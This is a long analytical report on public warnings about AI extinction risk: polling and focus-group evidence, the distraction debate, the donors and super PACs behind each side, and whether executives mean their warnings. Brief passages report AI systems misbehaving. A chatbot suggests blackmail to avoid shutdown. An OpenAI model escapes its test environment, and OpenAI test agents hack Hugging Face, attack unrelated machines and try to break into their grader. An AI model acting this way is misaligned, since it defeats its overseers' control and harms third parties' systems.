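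In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. The story began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes.

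Focus groups are small, and people in them influence one another, so this finding only hints at what might work. But it suggests that an extinction warning may be more effective as the end of a story than as an isolated announcement, which is how famous people usually give it.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics think extinction warnings do harm by distracting from problems AI already causes, such as misinformation, invasions of privacy and biased decisions. Timnit Gebru and a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* have both made this case.

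Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. Talk of existential risk has four supposed effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians write laws for future AI instead of the AI we have

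If the talk has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

Uuk and his co-authors doubt that warnings about AI drove investment in it, or that executives dominate the debate. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it would have attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. They point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside executives. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer, but readers can check these points for themselves.

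Critics often also accuse the speakers of self-serving motives. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes a former technology executive who calls such talk part fundraising and part ego. But sincere talk could distract people just as much, so the speakers' motives don't determine whether their warnings are a distraction.

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect the public. Across three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they randomly assigned participants to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result later.

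The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Even after reading them, people remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people can only worry so much, so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about immediate harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about attention over weeks and months, because participants read headlines and answered straight away, and reading about extinction didn't stop them from hearing about bias the next morning. An editor who gives the front page to Musk has to leave another story off it. People can become more concerned about one problem without becoming less concerned about another, but front pages, budgets and parliamentary time are limited.

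Some groups working on AI's present harms received more funding after the spring of 2023, which suggests that extinction warnings did not draw money away from that work. In August of that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also raised its yearly support for Gebru's research institute from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

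These are a few grants from sympathetic funders, and foundations may have planned them months earlier. They can't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they make a sudden collapse in funding implausible.

Google searches from the same period show no general loss of attention either. Searches for AI ethics researchers and their organisations mostly held steady or rose during and after the coverage of extinction risk. Greater interest in existential risk was correlated with slightly fewer searches about AI and copyright, but slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Other events could have affected all of these at once, so the correlations are weak evidence in either direction.

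Critics can accept all of this and still reply that the warnings matter for their effect on policymakers, not the public. Ministers and their advisers decide what a law will cover, and an experiment on paid survey respondents doesn't measure how they react. A minister who has just met Altman may come away with different priorities even if no voter's priorities have changed.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order of that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which suggests that his government had not forgotten about present harms. The British AI summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the other dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers justified this focus by saying that an international meeting should deal with global dangers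 and that other processes already covered the rest.

Survey experiments can reach some policymakers, as Poliquin and Hou did with 514 officials. A similar experiment could give legislators a briefing on extinction, a briefing on present harms or no briefing, and then ask them to divide ten hours of hearings among several topics. Legislators would have to take time from one topic to give more to another, whereas they can say they are very concerned about all of them. For now, there is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms, but the question remains open for officials.

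### What polls can add

A series of polls can show that opinion has changed, but not what caused the change. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

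Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when both open letters of 2023 were published. The figure then stayed the same through two more years of warnings. The famous warnings may have helped raise it, but there is no sign that repeating them raised it further.

Worry about losing control of AI has been similarly stable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite British government polling from 2023 and a survey from June 2025, and in both about 60 per cent of people were concerned. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, ran the 2025 survey, which covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This is some evidence against the prediction that heavy coverage would make the public rank AI higher. But most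 of the coverage was about other aspects of AI, and wars and prices were also in the news.

In the same survey, more people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind (42 per cent) than thought they did (33 per cent). An AI company's chief executive who warns about the technology therefore starts with a sceptical audience, though some sceptics may believe a warning more readily than a promise.

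Opinions of individual leaders can differ sharply by party. When Pew asked about Musk in early 2025, while he was working for President Trump, roughly three in four Republicans viewed him favourably and more than four in five Democrats viewed him unfavourably. About two-thirds of Americans viewed Mark Zuckerberg unfavourably. People may like Musk without trusting his judgement of AI, and his public quarrel with Trump a few months later may have changed some minds. Still, the gap between the parties was so wide that Musk's name on a warning would probably make Republicans more receptive to it and Democrats less so.

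AI itself divides voters much less. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by observing that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. That could change if people come to associate a warning about AI with one partisan billionaire.

None of these polls is recent enough to show whether Coxon's resignation or Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026 changed opinion. A poll taken just after these events would need to be repeated some months later, because a week of alarming headlines can shift answers briefly.

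### How the wording moves the answer

Polls from before and after a warning are hard to compare if the pollsters asked different questions. In the Indiana experiment, adding one sentence about discrimination lowered support for the law by about 10 points, although the law and the kind of people who answered stayed the same. A pollster who began a question on AI regulation with "Some experts worry that AI could cause human extinction" might get a similar shift, and a newspaper might report it as a change in public opinion.

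Two 2025 polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues measured different attitudes to AI's effect on jobs. Reuters and Ipsos asked about people in general, and found that 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Pew asked American workers for a prediction about themselves, and found that 32 per cent thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. The two results are compatible, because someone can think their own job is safe and still fear for other people's.

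Questions about extinction can mislead in more ways. The 70 per cent estimate at Harvard was for unimpeded development, and it included severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who gave that answer could still put the overall chance of extinction far lower if they expected governments to step in. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a survey in which 912 American college graduates put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2 per cent.

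The audiences were very different too, so the gap between 2 and 70 per cent isn't good evidence that people changed their minds between 2023 and 2026. The 2 per cent is also consistent with the polls in which about 60 per cent are concerned about losing control of AI. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance that everyone dies has good reason to be concerned, and a pollster who asks only about concern will count that person alongside someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

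## Who pays for the message

A rich person can also spread a warning without speaking publicly. Donors pay for institutes, research grants, fellowships, videos and election advertisements, and the people they pay speak in their own names. Someone who reads an open letter or watches a YouTube video about AI may not know that a billionaire helped pay for it. Other rich people pay to keep AI rules light, and they often let others speak publicly for them too.

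Researchers can follow some of this money. Most American non-profits must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which gives their total income, spending and the pay of senior staff. The public copy usually omits donors' names, so researchers often look for them in the grants that foundations list or the gifts that recipients announce. Political committees have to name their donors, but some get money from non-profits that don't disclose where their own funds come from.

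### One institute's accounts

The Future of Life Institute published three of the four open letters described earlier. Five people founded it in March 2014, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, shows that it spent only $22,410 that year. Its first well-known letter came out the following January, so it didn't need a large fortune to attract famous signatories.

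Musk's money arrived just afterwards. Open Philanthropy recounts that, after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, he announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) said that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and policy. The first round awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy, to two institutes that study large-scale risks.

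The gift also made news. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, listed eight outlets that had covered it, including *Wired* and *The Christian Science Monitor*. A donation like this can therefore draw attention to a warning years before any of the research it funds appears.

It is surprisingly hard to find the $10 million in the accounts.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending |
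|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019, each year | $2.1 million to $3.3 million | $1.3 million to $3.0 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million |

The institute received less than $10 million in every year before 2021. Musk may therefore have paid in instalments, though the figures don't prove it. If he paid the full $10 million by the end of 2019, he supplied nearly four-fifths of the $12.8 million the institute received from 2015 to 2019.

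Nearly all the money the Future of Life Institute received in 2021 came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values his gift of cryptocurrency at $665.8 million, but the institute ended up with much less. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute sold the gift's Shiba Inu tokens for around $500 million, and that Buterin had expected it to get no more than $10 million to $25 million. BingX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is not an ideal source, but the tax filings are roughly consistent with its account. They show losses on asset sales of about $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, which would reduce $665.8 million to about $450 million.

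The Future of Life Institute spent $379 million in 2022, but only about $2 million of that went on salaries. The institute describes Buterin's gift as partly an endowment, so much of the money probably went to related organisations that hold it for later use. The total therefore doesn't show how much the institute spent on campaigning.

Money that comes back from an endowment can look like a new donation. InfluenceWatch reports that the Future of Life Institute gave its 2023 income as $624,714, but the institute's tax filing shows contributions of $4,874,714. The difference is exactly $4.25 million, which looks more like a transfer than a collection of gifts. The institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show contributions of $45.2 million, although the institute says it did little fundraising that year and covered the gap from funds that work like an endowment. Adding up its contributions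 year by year would probably count part of Buterin's gift twice.

The gift helped change what the institute could do. Its filings show no salaries up to 2020. In 2024 it spent about $2.8 million on pay, and its senior staff included two directors of policy and a director of communications. The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence came from this much larger organisation.

Buterin dislikes some of the results. In March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, which he thought had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* adds that he didn't want people to take the donation as an endorsement of all the institute's policies. The institute calls the gift "large and unconditional", and Buterin seems to have had very little control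 over how the institute spent it.

### Other donors and the billion-dollar estimate

Tallinn gave about $200,000 when he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, credits him with contributing more than $1.6 million, including matching funds. He has also given $482,000 to a foundation that promotes having more children, so he has supported work on two of the dangers billionaires warn about. These sums are small compared with his fortune, which Forbes estimated at over $20 billion in November 2026, after Anthropic, in which he invested early, went public.

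Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives on a larger scale. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up a foundation called Good Ventures, whose partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The couple have given more than $4 billion through it, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health and animal rights among the causes as well as AI safety, so not all of that money paid for warnings about AI.

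*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology culture and criticises what she calls AI panic, tried to estimate the total. She mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, including university laboratories, non-profits and blogs, and traced much of their funding to a few donors. She concluded that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

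A total of this size is plausible, but it depends heavily on what is counted. Buterin's gift would make up two-thirds of $1 billion at its original value and about half at the value he gives. Counting money still in an endowment would produce a much higher total than counting only what organisations had spent. "Studying or reducing" also covers far more than publicity. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic on keeping AI under control.

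David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the estimate to make the stronger claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in their governments, media and recent economic history, so the gap can't show what effect the donors' money had. Extinction also ranked last in the American message tests described earlier, which would be surprising if a billion-dollar campaign had succeeded in frightening people about it.

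Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work promotes scientific and technological progress. It said that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented and less sinister than she and Sacks suggested. Weiss-Blatt maintains that the movement is directed from the top. Sharing donors and vocabulary doesn't prove that the groups coordinate what they say, but a reporter who quotes three of them may not have three independent sources.

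In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the same community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another by recruiting people and producing the knowledge the community relies on. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps the community's ideas in public debate.

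On this account, donors can have their greatest influence without telling anyone what to say. A grant helps a student enter the field, and ten years later that student may be the expert a newspaper calls. Ahmed and her colleagues interpreted the community's practices but didn't measure how much the money mattered. A shared culture doesn't make the community's conclusions wrong, but it can make people slower to notice a mistake that all their colleagues make.

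### Reporters and video makers

Some donors fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose supporters have included Open Philanthropy, pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms. The newsrooms edit the fellows' work, and the center says its donors have no say in the coverage. This protects individual articles from donors' influence, but a grant for reporting on AI can still affect how many articles a newsroom publishes on the subject.

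Journalists had a similar argument about Bill Gates in 2020, when Tim Schwab examined nearly 20,000 Gates Foundation grants for the *Columbia Journalism Review* and found that more than $250 million had gone to journalism. The recipients included the BBC, NBC and the American public broadcaster NPR. Schwab worried that news organisations would be reluctant to criticise a foundation that helped fund them. NPR said it kept funding separate from editorial decisions. Both could be right, because an editor can refuse every request from a donor and still have more reporters covering global health than she could afford without the grant.

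AI companies pay news organisations too. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, covers the money behind warnings about AI and discloses that the *Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI.

That report describes a newer way to reach the public, in which ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, pays popular video makers to cover the subject. The money mostly buys access to audiences that other people spent years building. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of *SciShow*, a popular science programme, received 1.8 million.

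The Future of Life Institute has a similar programme. It has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley, California, has stricter terms for video makers, requiring at least 60 per cent of what they publish during the course to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs and videos about extinction both count, so the rule controls the subject more than the opinion.

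The author and video maker Hank Green, whose *SciShow* carried the sponsored episode, evidently kept his own opinion. He told the *Post* that he took several views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Most of his viewers presumably saw the episode but not that remark, so ControlAI may have got what it wanted anyway.

The pursuit of views can also lead people to make videos more alarming, even if they have no donor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on another detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

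### The money on the other side

In August 2025 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a new *super PAC*. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it names its donors and doesn't coordinate its advertising with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules on AI that would override stricter state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September. The committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, although it planned to spend up to $125 million.

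Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in early 2026, the only contributions in the first-quarter filing by Leading the Future (2026). By April the committee claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that uses official campaign data, put the network's total at only $80.8 million in late November. The outside donations it lists add up to just under $76 million, so that total may count a $5 million transfer between two of the network's own committees twice. The network also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to disclose its donors, and some of the $140 million may have been pledges.

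Leading the Future opposes people who warn about AI, but many of its advertisements don't mention AI and instead discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the super PAC copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had succeeded in 2024 by talking about whatever mattered to voters. The donors get what they paid for if the right candidate wins, even if the advertisements don't change viewers' opinions about AI. Meta planned to put another $65 million into two committees of its own for state elections.

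The main network in favour of stricter rules, Public First, has rich backers too. Its parent body, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million, and a source told Axios in June that the company had given nothing more, which would make its share a quarter. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

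Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First couldn't pay for election advertisements, at least in federal races. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had restricted the money to educating the public and promoting safe AI. News organisations had widely assumed that it would fund election advertisements, and Public First benefited from the mistake because politicians and other donors thought it had a rich company behind its campaigns.

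The restriction raised the question of who was paying for the advertisements. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and when it gives money to super PACs, their filings list Public First Action rather than those donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way from undisclosed donors, not counting Anthropic's money. It found no other AI group doing this at the time, and noted that Public First Action lists transparency as its top policy issue. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, has taken money from donors who care about AI safety, so the article criticised a group on the same side as some of its own funders.

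| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI companies |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $20 million, not for federal elections |
| Total the group says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
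| Spending on the November 2026 midterm elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures for spending and victories come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report written just after the elections. Citation Needed gives only $37.3 million for Leading the Future's spending, but that covers just advertising and similar spending in federal races. Bloomberg also describes more than $2 million for a candidate for governor of Florida and may have counted other costs. Income figures can also lag behind spending figures. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that one committee in the network had spent $2.51 million by 1 December but had reported no income, because its income figures ended in late September.

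Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. In a Democratic primary in June, the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future put more than $4 million behind a Republican Senate candidate who lost a seat her party normally holds.

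Even when their candidates won, the donors did not always get the policies they wanted. Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor of Florida, won with Leading the Future's help and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Some of the network's donors also had second thoughts. After the campaign against Bores, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's involvement, and he dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

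Much of the money on both sides comes from people in the AI business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Andreessen among the donors who together gave more than $180 million to groups connected to the industry. Musk spent more than $445 million on the same elections, but his aims were much broader, so that sum can't be treated as money for or against AI regulation.

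### What a payment proves

A reliable record can prove who paid whom, how much and when, and a grant agreement may also show what the money was for. The Frame Fellowship's rule, for example, shows that its money affected which subjects people covered. If a fellow had devoted 10% of her videos to AI before the course and 60% during it, the sponsor would deserve much of the credit or blame for the change.

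It is rarely possible to tell from records that money changed anyone's opinion, because donors choose people who already agree with them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of researchers with grants from Moskovitz's foundation think AI could cause extinction, compared with 40 per cent of other researchers. The grants could have caused the gap, or the foundation could have picked applicants who were already worried. To find out, one would need to know what applicants thought before they applied, and to compare those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups had similar opinions beforehand and different ones three years later, the money would be a good explanation.

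An opinion that changed because of funding could still be right, as can a warning from someone who sells AI. A researcher who became worried about AI because of a grant may have learned something true, and a candidate who took Andreessen's money may be right that fifty sets of state rules would be a mess.

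## Whether the speakers mean what they say about AI

Payment records show who funded a warning, but not whether the person giving it believes it. An AI executive can be frightened of what they are building and also use that fear to sell it, though people usually treat these as alternatives. Instead of choosing between them, it is more useful to work out how a speaker would act under each explanation and compare that with what they did.

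### Three explanations

The speakers may believe what they say. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, because talk of danger implies that a product is extremely powerful, which impresses investors and customers. Others suspect that the speakers want to slow their rivals or steer lawmakers towards rules that suit them.

The marketing explanation draws heavily on the work of Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. If a company claims that its software can steer people's behaviour, for example, the critic warns that it will control us all, without checking whether it works. Vinsel's main targets were academics, journalists and film-makers, most of whom had no stake in the companies, so critics can act in good faith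 and still give people an inflated idea of a product.

What executives say in speeches doesn't help much in choosing between the three explanations, because sincere and insincere executives can give the same speech. A *costly signal* is better evidence. It is an act, such as giving up a fortune, that would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses. A *statement against interest* is one that would lose the speaker money, standing or freedom of action if people believed it.

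Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of sincere executives and 60 per cent of insincere ones would give a speech about extinction. A sincere executive is then only 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to give the speech. If 20 per cent of sincere executives but only 2 per cent of insincere ones would give up a year's lead over their rivals, a sincere executive is 10 times as likely to do so, which makes giving up the lead much stronger evidence of sincerity.

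| Explanation | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Expressing the same fears in private; paying for precautions; backing rules that bind one's own company | Laughing at the danger in private; skipping cheap precautions |
| Marketing | Warning most loudly when raising money; stressing dangers that flatter the product | Warning before having anything to sell; admitting faults that would put buyers off |
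| Strategy | Asking for limits that hurt rivals more; lobbying quietly against rules that bite | Backing limits that would hurt oneself most |

Continuing to build AI is missing from the table because it fits all three. An executive might put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent if a careless rival builds superintelligence first, and at 15 per cent if he does. On those invented numbers, a sincere person who can't stop the rival should keep building, which is also what a greedy person would do.

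### Musk's record

Marketing doesn't explain Musk's first warnings well. When he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, he had no AI laboratory. Tesla had just announced Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and fear of AI would presumably have made people slower to trust it. The next year he helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, and by OpenAI's account he gave it less than $45 million. He could easily afford that, but he received no shares in return, so the gift is modest evidence that he meant what he said.

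Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case, which went to trial in 2026, made public private emails from the company's early years, which are useful evidence because they weren't written for the public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both men seem to have believed that the technology would be powerful, rather than just saying so to attract investors.

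The emails also show a fight over control. When the founders discussed adding a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, according to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, warned him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over a human-level AI, which OpenAI had been founded partly to prevent anyone from having. The two sides chose which emails to release, so the selection isn't neutral, but the fear Musk expresses in them is largely about who would own a very powerful AI. That fear would give him a good reason to seek control himself, but so would ambition alone.

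The pause letter is the best evidence that the warnings are strategic. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, less than three weeks before the letter appeared with his name on it. A six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while xAI, which had no model yet, caught up. When Musk presented the new company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. His position is coherent, but it also suited his new company.

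Musk's support for a California AI bill in August 2024 is some evidence that his concern is sincere. The bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it. Musk said the state should probably pass it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI, as well. The governor vetoed the bill. Musk may have backed it partly to annoy OpenAI, but if his motives had been purely commercial, he could have stayed silent and let OpenAI lobby against it.

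The conduct of Musk's own laboratory, xAI, is harder to reconcile with great fear of AI. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the kind of safety report that its main rivals usually published, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a report the following month. Writing a report costs little compared with training a model, so the delay is some reason to doubt the sincerity of someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

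Belief seems the most likely explanation for what Musk said and did up to about 2018. Since 2023 he has acted roughly as a competitor would, whether or not he believes the warnings. He gave his odds in Riyadh while raising money for xAI, which fits the marketing explanation, but by then he had been making similar statements for ten years.

### Why other people signed the pause letter

Musk's motives are weak evidence about those of the other signatories. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the first hundred people on the list and interviewed those willing to talk. They published the results in 2023 as *Why They're Worried*.

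Relatively few of the interviewees expected AI to threaten humanity's existence soon. Many were more worried about how fast companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were racing, and about what would happen to society if it had no time to adjust. Many also doubted that a six-month pause would happen or do much good. They signed anyway, to start a public argument or to show that people inside the field were uneasy.

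The interviewees read and approved the descriptions of their views, which guards against misquotation but also let them revise their reasons afterwards. Those who agreed to talk may have differed from those who didn't. Even so, the study shows that not all the signatories were predicting doom and that most had no rival laboratory to protect, contrary to two common readings of the letter. Someone can sincerely sign a letter without believing its most alarming sentence, so researchers who use signatures to measure belief in extinction will overestimate it.

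### September 2026: the resignation

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

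The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement explains that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing it required little of the companies.

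Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September was much blunter. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

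He also anticipated the objection that such warnings are marketing, writing that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the next part of the post, in which he claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If that is true, it seriously weakens the marketing explanation, which predicts that they would express more fear in public than in private.

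Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, which was a costly signal, although how much he gave up is unknown. Axios reported that he still held equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry. But calling OpenAI irresponsible was unlikely to raise the value of his shares, unless it worked as criti-hype. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would.

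His colleagues still had jobs and shares to lose, so their replies may be more informative than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own odds. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

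Hubinger's admission comes close to a statement against interest. Saying that a product is frighteningly powerful could be a boast, but it is strange to tell customers that you don't know how to control it and may not find out in time, especially with a share sale approaching. The evidence is limited because the three colleagues who volunteered their agreement may not represent the staff, and because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI.

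If the warnings were a plan to get light regulation, they were a risky one, because politicians quickly reacted in ways that a company would not choose. Cruz, who had asked Musk about killer robots eighteen months earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and cited the builders' own admissions as his reason (Fortune (2026)).

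### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. Until then he had mostly argued that companies should invest in preventing harm while they advanced. One of his reasons was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its successors. Another was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a somewhat more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

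He proposed three steps. Every leading laboratory would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, under an antitrust waiver. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

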